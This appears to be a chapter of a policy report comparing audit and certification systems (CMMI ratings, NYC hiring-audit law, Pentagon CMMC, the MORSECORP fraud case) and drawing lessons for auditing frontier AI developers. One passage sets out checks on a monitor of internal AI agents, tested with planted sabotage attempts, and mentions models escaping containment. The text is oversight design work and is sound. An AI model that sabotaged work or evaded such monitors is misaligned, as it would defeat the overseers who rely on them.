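The register's entries can vary widely, even for two Chinese software departments with the same rating. One belongs to Yunnan China Aviation StarBeidou, a satellite navigation company, and the other to Anhui Guotai Epoint Software, which supplies governments and large companies.

| | StarBeidou | Epoint |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Level 3 | Level 3 |
| Valid | November 2022 to November 2025 | June 2024 to June 2027 |
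| Projects listed | 4, with names and descriptions | 5, each marked "*Sensitive" |
| What a reader learns about them | Two systems for evaluating people's work, one for managing examinations and one marketing app for a bank | Four develop new products and one maintains existing ones |
| Location of the work | Kunming | Not given |

The first entry shows a buyer that the department had only 18 people and that its projects were small administrative systems, so the rating would be little evidence that it could build something large. The entry also names the bank branch that ordered the app, and a buyer could ask the branch how it turned out. Epoint's entry describes the department's business in general terms but gives no project that a buyer could ask about.

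A company can have good reasons to use the "sensitive" label. The Business Transformation Institute pointed out in 2008 that it could let defence contractors publish appraisals of classified programmes without revealing secrets. Epoint may have promised its customers confidentiality. But a reader can't distinguish a company with secrets from one that would rather not answer questions. CMMI Institute's *Contact Information for Projects and Organizational Support Functions* (2013) requires a company that uses the label to name one of its own staff, not a consultant or the appraiser, to answer questions, so the buyer depends on what the company chooses to say.

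Even StarBeidou's entry leaves out the weaknesses the appraisal team found and the team's ratings of individual practice areas. Schaeffer and colleagues thought a profile of capability levels in those areas was more useful to a buyer than the single maturity level.

### False and forged certificates

A register is useful against outright fraud only if someone consults it. CMMI Institute says in *False CMMI Certification* that it frequently hears of companies presenting certificates that match no appraisal on record. Many of these reports come from people who were checking bids and could not find the bidder on the register.

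Most of these certificates come from firms that have no licence to conduct appraisals. The institute names four, including Vintage Certifications Inc. and Regal Register (UK) Limited. In other cases, someone had altered a genuine certificate to show a different company's name, without the knowledge of the appraiser named on it. More rarely, a licensed appraiser or partner firm had given a company a rating without appraising it. The institute ended those appraisers' certifications and the partners' agreements.

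The institute does not issue certificates to companies. It lets its partners issue them but advises against it, because forgers can copy a genuine certificate. A ban would make checking easier for buyers, who could then disregard every CMMI certificate and rely on the register alone. The institute reissued its warning in July 2025, so forgery is evidently still a problem many years after the register was introduced. Reports to the institute can't show how common forgery is, because people don't report certificates that fool them.

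### From level for life to three years

A genuine rating could also mislead if it was old. Before 2006, no firm rule set when a rating expired, and companies could advertise one indefinitely. Critics called this "level for life". Version 1.2 of CMMI limited a rating to three years, after which the company needed a new appraisal.

Three years is a compromise. A Defense Department memorandum of 1999, reprinted in ISACA's handbook, had encouraged officials to reuse evaluations that were less than two years old. A simple model shows what the choice costs. If companies fall below their level at random, at a steady rate, the share of unexpired ratings that are still true is

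(1 − e^(−kT)) ÷ (kT)

where T is the validity period in years and k is the average number of such falls per year. Suppose a company has a 20% chance of slipping in any year, which makes k about 0.22. With a three-year limit, 73% of the unexpired ratings are true and 27% are false, even if every appraiser was right on the day. A two-year limit reduces the false share to 19%, but companies must pay for appraisals half as often again.

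A limit of this kind would not have solved the problem that most annoyed the defence sponsors, who found that suppliers did not consistently apply their appraised practices to projects after winning the contract. A supplier needs the rating to win the work, but following the practices afterwards takes time and money, and by then the customer has already committed itself. The new project may also have started after the appraiser chose the sample, in which case no appraiser has looked at it. *Maintain control*, Temin's 2002 editorial for Government Computer News, advised agencies to ask whether the developers behind a rating still worked for the company and would work on the agency's project. That is a better question than whether the rating has expired, though the buyer would have to keep asking it until the project ended.

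Under current rules, a rating from a full Benchmark Appraisal lasts three years, according to CMMI Institute's *Appraisals*. A company can extend it by two years at a time with lighter Sustainment Appraisals, up to three in a row, so it can go nine years between full appraisals. A working group of NDIA, a US defence industry association, proposed a similar scheme in the early 2010s with a maximum of five years between full appraisals.

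A Sustainment Appraisal needs a team of only two, while a full appraisal needs at least four. CMMI Institute's *Sustainment Appraisals*, published in February 2026, explains that the lead appraiser examines a third of the sample in depth, including any weaknesses from the previous appraisal, and reviews the rest only at a high level. The steward's computer system selects most of the in-depth third, and the lead appraiser chooses the rest of the sample.

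This arrangement may be no worse. A company that uses all its extensions sees an appraiser four times in nine years instead of three, and rechecking known weaknesses is a sensible use of a short visit. This suits a stable company, but one that hires rapidly or moves into new work needs the full examination. The institute decides case by case which companies qualify for an extension, based on the lead appraiser's analysis.

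### New York's hiring audits

New York City tried to regulate hiring software mainly by requiring employers to publish audit results. Its Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers software that scores or selects job applicants. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for racial and gender bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website and tell applicants about the tool.

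In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students check 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%).

The researchers could not conclude from this that employers were breaking the law on a large scale. The law applies only if a tool's score is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor or can overrule a human judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet this test, and two employers with identical software can reach different answers. An employer with no audit on its website might not use such a tool, might consider its tool exempt, might still be looking for an auditor, or might have received a bad result and hidden it. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that break the law.

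Employers had a financial reason not to publish unfavorable audits. The maximum fine was $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a published audit that revealed discrimination could lead to a much more expensive lawsuit. This may also explain why the published results were so favorable. Regulators often treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as a warning sign, and nearly all the reported ratios were above that threshold.

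Selective publication can produce this result even if many tools are biased. Suppose 600 employers have good audit results and 400 have bad ones. If half of those with good results publish them, but only 5% of those with bad results do, readers will see 300 good results and 20 bad ones. About 94% of the published results will be good, although only 60% of all results are.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, searched for longer and found 116 audits in 44 reports by November 2024. These covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies. The city kept no central register, so the team spent hundreds of hours searching websites. Employers and auditors often replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so a reader a year later could not tell whether a tool had become more or less fair. One report disappeared before the team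 had saved a proper copy.

The state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that he found the enforcement "ineffective". His staff reviewed 32 companies and identified 17 possible breaches, whereas the city had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says the city had particular trouble with employers that disclosed neither their use of AI nor an audit.

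The difference between 17 and 1 suggests that many of the companies that published nothing were in breach, though these breaches are unproven. It also shows that a regulator who reads only what companies publish will miss those that publish nothing. A better law would require every employer above a certain size to file either an audit or a signed statement that it uses no such tool. Filing nothing would then be a breach in itself, and a false statement would be easier to punish than a failure to publish is now.

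### Expiry conditions for AI audits

Frontier AI developers change their models and safeguards far more often than a software company changes its processes, so a validity period borrowed from CMMI would not work, as the formula above shows. The table gives the share of unexpired findings that still describe what the auditor examined, both for the software company in that example and for an AI system that undergoes an important change every eight weeks on average. The eight-week figure is only illustrative.

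| Validity period | Software company | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 73% | 5% |
| 1 year | 90% | 15% |
| 13 weeks | 97% | 49% |
| 4 weeks | 99% | 79% |

Even a four-week limit would leave a fifth of the AI findings out of date, and no auditor could repeat a deep examination every month. It is therefore more practical to let a finding lapse when its assumptions fail, as Brundage and colleagues propose. Each finding would list the model version, its safety settings and how the developer makes it available, along with the changes important enough to suspend the finding until the auditor has looked again.

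Suppose an auditor finds that a developer's monitoring system covers all the work of its internal AI agents and catches at least 90% of planted attempts at sabotage. The conditions might be these:

| Condition | What suspends the finding | How the auditor would know |
|---|---|---|
| The agents use the model that the auditor tested | The developer trains it further or replaces it | A daily comparison of the model file's digital fingerprint |
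| The monitor sees all their work | A team runs agents outside it | A count of tasks run against tasks monitored |
| The monitor's settings stay the same | Someone changes its instructions or alarm threshold | A log that the developer cannot edit |
| The monitor still catches 90% | It does worse on new planted attempts | A fresh batch of 20 attempts each month |

The first three checks take little effort because a computer can make them continuously. The fourth can fail by chance. A monitor that catches 95% of attempts will miss three or more out of 20 about 7.5% of the time. Over a year, it has a 61% chance of failing at least one monthly test even if it has not got any worse. Brundage and colleagues warn auditors against overreacting to changes, and a suspension should mean that the auditor is checking, not that the system has become dangerous. If half of all findings are suspended at any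 time, readers will start to ignore the label.

It is harder to settle who should decide whether a change matters. Accountants have conventions about how large an error must be before it counts, but AI auditors have nothing comparable. If developers decide for themselves, they have the same freedom as New York's employers, who could decide that the law did not apply to them. It would be safer to suspend a finding automatically on the basis of simple facts, such as a changed model file, and let the auditor decide whether to restore it. Developers should also announce changes in advance, as Brundage and colleagues propose, so that the review can begin before the old finding lapses.

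Readers need somewhere to see which findings still hold. Brundage and colleagues suggest a public tracker, run by an oversight body, showing each company's policies, the rules that apply to it, its lead auditor and the latest conclusions. Two changes to this proposal would avoid the defects of the CMMI register and New York's websites. The tracker should list every frontier developer, including those that have never been audited, and it should keep findings after they expire, because customers would want to know if a developer's findings keep lapsing.

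### Limits on redaction and delay

A developer that can't stop an auditor from publishing may still weaken a report by removing parts of it or delaying it. Anthropic and OpenAI can both require evaluators to remove confidential information, and OpenAI can also ask for a delay. Some of these removals and delays are necessary, but developers could overuse them. The "sensitive" label in CMMI also had a good purpose, yet a company can apply it to every project on its list.

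Brundage and colleagues propose that the board, the relevant executives and in some cases regulators get the full audit report, while other employees and government bodies could get a lightly edited one. The company could publish a summary if the auditor attested that it was fair. An arbitrator, or eventually a body that sets auditing standards, would settle disputes over what was cut. Either would be an improvement on the appeals open to Transluce, which end with a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

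Developers should not be able to remove certain facts from a published audit report. Brundage and colleagues want outsiders to see at least the audit's scope, level of assurance and conclusions. Readers would also need to know when the examination took place, whether the finding still holds and whether the developer's cuts removed evidence that the finding depended on. Publishing this information would be of little help to criminals or competitors.

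Publication delays need a fixed limit because they can make a report obsolete. If the system changes every eight weeks on average and the developer holds the report for eight weeks, there is about a 37% chance (e^−1) that the report still describes the current system when it appears. But a developer may need that long to repair a dangerous fault. In that case, the auditor could immediately publish a short notice saying that it had found a serious problem and when the details would follow. Customers could then decide whether to keep using the system in the meantime.

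## Who checks the appraisers and punishes false ratings

Even a complete and current register contains only what appraisers reported, so someone has to check the appraisers. In the CMMI system the steward checks them, a job the SEI took on reluctantly.

### From rare penalties to live audits

In 2004 about 220 people had SEI authorisation to lead CMM assessments. The SEI had always reserved the right to remove appraisers who cheated or did poor work, but veterans told Koch that it had rarely done so in the early years. It would acknowledge only one recent revocation, of an appraiser who had improperly awarded a level 4. Humphrey saw no reason for the SEI to become a governing body, arguing that buyers would still have to do their homework. But buyers could not check appraisers' disciplinary records, because the SEI kept them secret.

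By November 2006 the SEI was auditing every CMMI appraisal, mostly by reviewing records. Hayes, who managed quality for the appraisal programme, said staff first checked that the record was complete and then looked for problems in its contents. They raised unusual patterns with the appraiser and the company, and an ethics hotline took reports of misconduct. Hayes noted that lead appraisers said "thank you" when the SEI audited them. Honest appraisers have a reason to welcome audits, since dishonest competitors take their business, but they might also have been grateful because the audits seldom hurt anyone.

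A year later the SEI was hiring senior staff to do more audits on site. Visits after an appraisal had proved "very challenging", according to Hayes, so auditors would now attend during the appraisal to assure quality rather than to mentor the appraisers. The SEI would choose some appraisals at random and others because a particular event had raised concern.

### What an audit consists of today

Random selection is still one way to choose appraisals for audit. According to the audit guide of CMMI Institute, others include a complaint, contradictory data, a suspicious pattern in an appraiser's work or a request from the sponsor. The guide describes three kinds of appraisal audit:

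- In a directed interview, an auditor questions the lead appraiser in depth about one concern.
- In a desktop audit, the auditor reads documents from the appraisal and checks whether they justify the team's judgements.
- In an intensive audit, the auditor watches the entire appraisal, or reviews it in detail afterwards.

None of these checks is quite like the back-checks in Gujarat, where engineers took the measurements again themselves. An auditor who watches an appraisal sees the same sample of projects as the appraiser and meets the same staff, who may have had a month to rehearse. It helps that the auditor may speak to any employee who does the work. But the lead appraiser learns of the audit in advance and must tell the sponsor, so the company usually has some time to prepare for the auditor too.

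Audits now take place by video unless the institute agrees otherwise. The auditor can ask the lead appraiser for a plane ticket, hotel bill or passport, presumably to confirm that the appraiser visited the company. The auditor can also demand the contract between the appraiser's firm and the company, which would reveal any written promise of a particular level.

Auditors need at least ten years' experience as lead appraisers, or the equivalent, and work for the institute or its affiliates as employees or contractors. At least one other expert reviews each report. These requirements give the institute people who can recognise a bad statistical model, but a contractor might hesitate to end the career of someone in the same small profession.

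The purpose of an audit also seems to have changed since 2007. CMMI Institute's current policy describes the goal as mentoring appraisers and improving their work, though the guide puts verifying the result first. Mentoring is a good response to an appraiser who misunderstands control limits, but not to one who sells ratings.

### Penalties without names

The institute's guide lists the selling of levels and the acceptance of bribes among ethics violations, alongside badly managed conflicts of interest. For each violation, staff use a scoring method that takes account of intent, severity and earlier offences, and then apply their own judgement. The corrective-action policy of CMMI Institute sets out the possible penalties:

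| Penalty | When the institute uses it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Usually a first or less serious violation | A notice that repetition may bring a heavier penalty |
| Coaching | To help someone correct or avoid a problem | Advice from an expert |
| Probation | Repeated or more serious violations | The appraiser keeps working, typically under a mentor, usually for three to six months |
| Suspension | Repeated or more serious violations | The appraiser must stop, usually for three to six months |
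| Decertification | Serious violations | Permanent loss of the licence, and possibly of the firm's licence too |

The institute can also reject the appraisal and refuse to recognise future appraisals of a company that misrepresented itself. The refusal is important because few other penalties fall on the company that wanted the false rating.

The policy calls decertification "never the first choice". This is fair to people who make mistakes, but an appraiser who expects only a warning for a first offence has little to lose. In the inequality from the discussion of payment, where cheating is worthwhile if G > p × L, that appraiser's L is close to zero. The institute could reduce this danger by stating that it will always revoke the licence of an appraiser who deliberately inflates a rating, a decision its policy leaves to its discretion.

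Outsiders rarely learn about any of this. The institute shares lessons from its audits at conferences and in training without naming the appraisers or companies. When it suspends an appraiser, it removes the suspended credentials from its public directory, so a buyer who checked every week might notice a missing name but would not know why. The institute is evidently willing to publicise fraud by unlicensed firms but not by its own licence holders.

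Anonymity protects appraisers who are falsely accused, and appraisers may speak more freely to an auditor if a mistake will not ruin their reputation. Neither reason applies once the institute has found deliberate fraud and the appraiser has lost any appeal. An appraiser who loses a licence may have signed dozens of ratings that are still valid, and the customers relying on them have no way to know that they should recheck them. While an audit is open, the institute may delay the appraiser's other pending appraisals, but its policies do not require it to re-examine those it has already accepted.

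### How often the steward finds inflation

The institute publishes no count of its audits, rejected appraisals or decertified appraisers. It says it aims to audit as many appraisals as possible, with special emphasis on levels 4 and 5, but does not say what share that is.

Suppose the institute re-examined 100 randomly chosen appraisals and found 5 inflated. With 95% confidence, the true rate would lie between about 1.6% and 11.3%, or roughly 80 to 580 of the 5,120 appraisals in 2025. That range is wide, but even this modest sample would be enough for buyers to see whether inflation was occasional or common. The institute should report random audits separately from those prompted by complaints, which will naturally find more wrongdoing.

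Publishing the numbers would also show whether audits deter cheating. If the institute audited 10% of appraisals at random and each audit had a 50% chance of exposing an inflated rating, p would be 5%. The invented appraiser in the earlier example, who stood to gain $60,000 and lose $600,000, could still expect to profit from cheating. The institute would need to audit at least 20% to change that, which would have meant about 1,000 audits in 2025.

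Outside evidence matters more because of how the steward is funded. In 2004 the SEI's main funder was the Defense Department, which bought software and lost money when ratings were wrong. The institute, by contrast, earns appraisal fees. It still has a long-term reason to be strict, because nobody would pay for a rating that buyers no longer believed. But buyers will stop believing ratings only if they hear about the inflation, and the institute holds most of the information about it. The institute also decides appeals under its own rules. It is a useful first check but should not be the only one. A large buyer or an outside body could commission the random sample and publish the result.

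### The Pentagon's cybersecurity certification

The Defense Department has since built a stricter system, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which covers how contractors protect sensitive but unclassified information. The SEI helped write the first version, but CMMC is separate from CMMI.

Contractors had previously assessed themselves. They had to follow 110 security requirements from a federal standard, NIST SP 800-171, and from late 2020 many had to send the department a score. A high score cost nothing to claim, and the department checked only a small share. Its inspector general had already found in 2019 that contractors did not apply the required controls consistently. The new system keeps self-assessment only where a mistake should do less damage:

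| CMMC level | Requirements | Who assesses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 basic ones | The contractor, every year |
| 2 | All 110 | An accredited private firm every three years, or the contractor itself for some contracts |
| 3 | The 110 and 24 more | Government assessors, every three years |

A private nonprofit, the Cyber AB, accredits the assessment firms under the department's supervision. Each firm must first pass an assessment of its own security by the same government team that handles level 3. A firm or assessor that has helped a company prepare may not assess it for three years. This rule is much clearer than what the SEI had in 2007, when it was still debating how much coaching was too much.

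Contractors at level 2 still choose and pay their assessors, so the system keeps the weakness that caused trouble in Gujarat. Level 3 removes that weakness by using government assessors, but the government has only enough of them for the contracts it considers most sensitive. CMMC also requires a senior official of the contractor to affirm each year that the company still complies, which makes it easier to hold the company liable if the statement is false.

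### A score of 104 that was really −142

MORSECORP, a software company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, worked for the Army and the Air Force. According to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*, the company admitted in 2025 that it had reported its score to the Defense Department as 104, near the maximum of 110, in January 2021. It also admitted that an outside consultant told it in July 2022 that the real score was −142.

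A score can fall far below zero because a company starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each requirement it has not met, depending on the danger, down to a minimum of −203. MORSECORP claimed to have lost 6 of the 313 possible points, or 2%, but the consultant's figure meant it had lost 252, or 81%. Two competent assessors might disagree over a few requirements, but they would hardly disagree over enough to explain that difference.

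The company left the old score in place for another eleven months. Its head of security, Kevin Berich, sued the company and its chief executive in January 2023, according to Foley (2025). His lawsuit, rather than a routine check of the score, began the case. The government sent a subpoena that March, and MORSECORP corrected the score in June, almost two and a half years after the false figure entered the department's system.

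MORSECORP also admitted that it used an outside email host without making sure the host met federal security standards, and that it went three years without a complete security plan for its systems. Ridgway, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Government Contractor Settles FCA Case Over Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Violations*, link the case to CMMC. But the score that MORSECORP misstated came from the older self-assessment, so the case is better evidence of why the department wanted outside assessors than of how well they work.

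### Liability under the False Claims Act

Berich sued under the False Claims Act, a Civil War-era law that punishes people who knowingly make false claims for government money. "Knowingly" covers deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth as well as lying. The falsehood must also matter to the government's decision to pay. A company that breaks the law can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim.

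A private person can bring the case on the government's behalf. *Our Successes*, by Berich's law firm, Whistleblower Law Collaborative, explains that the complaint is sealed at first and that a successful whistleblower gets 15% to 30% of the money recovered. Berich received $851,000 of the $4.6 million, or 18.5%.

This changes the incentives as a steward's audits cannot, because an auditor sees a company for a few days, while the head of security works there all year and knows where to look. Tripling the damages also raises the cost of getting caught. If a contractor's gain equals the government's loss and the contractor must repay three times that amount, cheating pays only when the chance of detection is below one in three. The real threshold depends on penalties, legal costs and the settlement amount, since most cases never reach a verdict.

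Arnold & Porter's *DOJ's Civil-Cyber Fraud Initiative Strikes Again* (2025) counts the settlement as the ninth under a programme the Justice Department announced in 2021. The two largest had brought in about $11 million each. Nine settlements in more than three years is not many for an industry with tens of thousands of contractors. But Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* (2025) describes this settlement as the first to punish a defence contractor for failing to correct its own score after an outsider found a lower one. A company that commissions an honest assessment now has to act on it. Some may avoid commissioning one, which is another argument for making outside assessments compulsory.

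In principle, the same law could apply to a contractor that knowingly used a false CMMI level to win federal work, such as the company in Smith's story. The law would not help an outsourcing firm's private customers, who would have to sue for fraud or breach of contract at their own expense.

### An auditor of AI auditors

METR, Apollo Research or any newcomer can call itself an AI auditor without anyone's approval, and no official body can disqualify it for bad work. Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that has supervised auditors of American companies since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It would set standards, inspect audits, fine auditors and withdraw their accreditation. The government would have the final say over its standards, but the body could pay higher salaries than a government agency, which matters because AI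 companies compete for the same people.

They would also protect it from the industries it oversees. Many of its board members would come from outside both AI and auditing, its funding would come from several sources, and more than one government could appoint and remove members. CMMI's steward has shown why the source of funding matters. Until such a body exists, they suggest that companies, investors, insurers and philanthropists pay for independent studies of audit quality, with public results at least every quarter.

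One inspection method they propose is for a second auditor to repeat an audit with the same access as the first, which is the closest equivalent to a Gujarat back-check. The first auditor should not know in advance which audits the inspectors will choose. The developer would have to keep the exact model version, its settings and the relevant records, because a model that has changed since the first audit may give different results for innocent reasons. A second team could also examine evidence that the public cannot see, such as the material Anthropic removed from METR's November report.

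The two auditors may disagree without either being dishonest, as software assessors often did in the SPICE trials. The inspectors should therefore first measure how often competent auditors disagree, then investigate those whose findings are consistently milder. Because so few groups have experience, the second auditor might also be a competitor or collaborator of the first. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academic researchers as auditors, which could provide more people for both jobs.

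### The FRONTIER Act

The Obernolte-Trahan bill, introduced in July 2026, would put much of this into law. CAISI would have run the system under an earlier draft, according to the Institute for Law and AI. The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) instead gives the job to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would license "independent verification organisations". Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire one.

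An applicant would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit its methods for approval. The under secretary could order another assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" an earlier finding, which is similar to a back-check. The bill does not require a fixed number of these repeat assessments, and without random selection a verifier might expect one only after an accident.

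The rules on losing a licence are unusually strict. An organisation can lose its licence if a model it verified turns out not to meet the required level of safety, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. This gives verifiers a strong reason to find faults, which CMMI appraisers lack. It could also lead verifiers to protect themselves by recommending every precaution they can think of, until developers can't tell which ones matter.

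The bill is more lenient in other ways. It forbids verifiers from knowingly misrepresenting their findings, but its verification section sets no fine for doing so, whereas developers that break the verification rules could owe up to $1 million per violation for each day it continued. The main penalty for verifiers would be losing their licence, though other federal laws on false statements could still apply. The licensing rules don't require the under secretary to publish the reasons for withdrawing a licence, so Congress could repeat one of CMMI's mistakes.

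Licensed verifiers would also have almost complete immunity from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they had assessed. Victims could sue only for death or serious physical injury and would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Even a verifier that took a bribe to approve a model would not have to compensate a city for billions of dollars of property damage.

Some protection from liability is sensible because a small evaluator could never pay for a catastrophe, and might refuse to examine the most dangerous models if one mistake could bankrupt it. Brundage and colleagues accept this, but they recommend protecting only auditors who follow good practice, and they warn against leaving neither auditor nor developer liable. The bill gives immunity only to the verifier, so the developer can still be sued. It would be even safer if a verifier lost its immunity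 whenever it knowingly falsified a report.

### The dispute over Anthropic's draft

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department. Developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. The main differences from the FRONTIER Act concern the government's power over evaluators and models:

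| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who may evaluate | Organisations the Commerce Department has licensed | Organisations that register and certify their own fitness |
| Who sets standards for evaluators | The department | Not the department; Congress would need to pass another law |
| How the government stops a dangerous model | The secretary issues an emergency order, effective on delivery | The department must persuade a federal court |
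| Evaluator's deadline to report an imminent catastrophic risk | 72 hours | 72 hours |

*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) collects critics' objections to the company's draft bill. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI predicted that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The draft would also override state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting, so states could not fix this with their own rules. A court deciding whether to block a model would have to consider how that might harm its developer and users, but the draft did not require it to weigh the harm of leaving the model in use. Hashim found parts of the draft better than the FRONTIER Act, including its provisions on security and on models that escape containment.

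Anthony Cimino, who heads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft put some of the company's published ideas into legal language and was not a complete list of what it wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes the reply. Cimino argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and that courts should guard against its abuse. He took the thresholds for intervention, more than $1 billion in damage or 50 people killed or seriously injured, from California law, but accepted that it was probably time to review them. He also promised to clarify that states would keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators.

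Mowshowitz was not persuaded. He wanted the government to be able to stop a model first and argue in court afterwards, because some mistakes with frontier AI may be impossible to undo. He also pointed out that the evaluator a developer picks may be the government's only source of information from inside the company. In that case, if the evaluator were weak, the department would miss the danger and then have little evidence to take to court.

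There is a reasonable case for registration without a licence. A slow licensing office could keep the few capable evaluators waiting. Under the FRONTIER Act, the duty to hire a verifier would begin only a year after the first suitable licence is granted. An administration could also refuse a licence to an evaluator whose findings it disliked. Anthropic's worry about government power is plausible too. Even Hashim, who thinks the draft is weak, describes the company as the target of a "capricious executive branch".

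On evaluators, though, the critics have the better argument. CMMI's steward can take away a dishonest appraiser's licence, but an evaluator that certifies itself has no licence to revoke. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had called for a "qualified" independent evaluator, and that word means little if evaluators judge their own qualifications. But licences alone would not prevent the competition that Bullock predicts, so AI auditors would also need regular re-examination and published penalties to give them a reason to be strict. Letting rejected evaluators appeal to a court could address the risk of political abuse.

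### When a developer's safety claim is false

An honest AI auditor may still have to rely on a developer's false statement. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation for large developers. The FRONTIER Act would forbid false statements in the reports that accompany new models. Both exempt statements made reasonably and in good faith, which is necessary because a developer can sincerely believe a safety test that later proves wrong.

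The False Claims Act could apply when a developer sells to the federal government. If a contract required a certain standard of safety testing and the developer knowingly reported tests it had not done, it could owe three times the government's loss. The contract would have to state the requirement precisely, as MORSECORP's contracts did. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments demand audits when they buy AI for fields such as health and defence. But the Act would not cover a developer that keeps its best models for internal use or sells only to private customers.

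On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026), the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Unlike in the MORSECORP case, where the government could compare two scores on the same scale, a court would have to decide what OpenAI should have foreseen and which safeguards would have been adequate. The AI industry has few agreed standards to help it decide.

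Good audits could make such cases easier to judge. If an auditor had warned of the fault that caused an incident, the developer could hardly call it unforeseeable. That gives developers a reason to act on warnings, but also a reason to stop auditors from writing them down. The law should therefore require developers to keep full audit reports. The FRONTIER Act would require them to do so for at least five years.

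### Protecting and paying whistleblowers

At MORSECORP the outside consultant found the true score, but an employee's lawsuit brought the case to the government. An AI company's staff may likewise know that it has skipped a test, hidden a model from an auditor or switched off a monitor. California's law protects some of them. Anthropic, which endorsed the law, notes that it covers reports of legal violations and of specific, substantial dangers to the public from catastrophic risk. The protection applies mainly to employees whose work involves assessing or managing those risks, so an engineer elsewhere in the company who finds a problem may have less protection.

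The FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public report a serious safety incident confidentially. But the under secretary would be required to review only the reports that developers submit, and review of the others would be optional. If Congress has to choose which reports must be reviewed, it should choose those from the public, since a developer that hides an incident will not report it.

Protection from dismissal also may not be enough, because an employee who exposes a developer could still lose friends, future jobs and the value of any shares. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest paying bounties to people who reveal that a company has deceived its auditors or left out something important. A share of 15% to 30% of a $1 million fine would be $150,000 to $300,000, which might not make up for what a senior researcher stands to lose. A share of a much larger penalty, or a fixed minimum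 award, would be a stronger incentive.

Bounties could also attract weak or malicious accusations, and someone hoping for a larger reward might wait while the problem grew. The False Claims Act discourages waiting by generally allowing only the first person to report a fraud to bring the case. An AI law could copy that rule and pay extra for a warning that came before anyone was hurt.

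## Complete audit designs compared

An audit design that prevents one kind of failure may do nothing about another, so a fair comparison has to consider each design as a whole.

### Six designs and seven failures

A developer can seek a familiar credential, either a maturity rating such as CMMI AIM or a management-system certificate under ISO/IEC 42001. It can also hire an evaluator for a set task, or let assessors work inside the company for weeks or months. Alternatively, a common fund could assign and pay accredited private auditors, a government body could test the models itself, or an insurer could refuse to cover a developer that did not meet a standard.

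*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the cybersecurity evaluation company Irregular, is an example of a set task. It compares OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the older GPT-5.6 Sol. In one group of tests, the models had to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% with Sol to 63% with Astra on "Easy" challenges, from 15% to 30% on "Medium" ones and from 17% to 39% on "Hard" ones, but neither model solved an "Elite" challenge. Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so the labels are a poor guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model. A reader who saw only the Elite result would also get a very different impression from one who saw only the Easy result.

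In the table below, "good", "fair" and "poor" describe how well a design guards against each failure. The word in brackets shows whether the mark rests on evidence, which may come from other industries, or on argument alone.

| Failure | Rating or certificate | Evaluator for a set task | Embedded assessors | Assigned auditors, common fund | Government tester | Insurer-backed standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
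| Bought results | Poor (evidence) | Poor (argument) | Fair (argument) | Good (evidence) | Good (argument) | Fair (argument) |
| Chosen samples | Fair (evidence) | Poor (evidence) | Fair (evidence) | Good (argument) | Fair (argument) | Unknown |
| Staged evidence | Poor (evidence) | Fair (evidence) | Fair (argument) | Fair (argument) | Fair (evidence) | Unknown |
| Drifting thresholds | Poor (evidence) | Fair (argument) | Fair (evidence) | Fair (argument) | Fair (evidence) | Fair (argument) |
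| Weak links to outcomes | Fair (evidence) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Fair (argument) |
| Stale results | Poor (evidence) | Poor (argument) | Fair (argument) | Fair (argument) | Poor (evidence) | Fair (argument) |
| Unpunished falsehood | Poor (evidence) | Poor (argument) | Poor (argument) | Fair (evidence) | Fair (argument) | Fair (argument) |

Only 16 of the 42 marks are based on evidence, and 7 of those are in the first column. Ratings and certificates look worst partly because people have had decades to watch them fail. The newer designs might look just as bad after being used for as long.

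The two evidence marks for assigned auditors come from the Gujarat experiment, a randomised trial. No other column is supported by one, which is the best reason to prefer this design. Its "good" mark for samples depends on the auditor being able to sample from a complete list of models and training runs, which no developer has yet provided.

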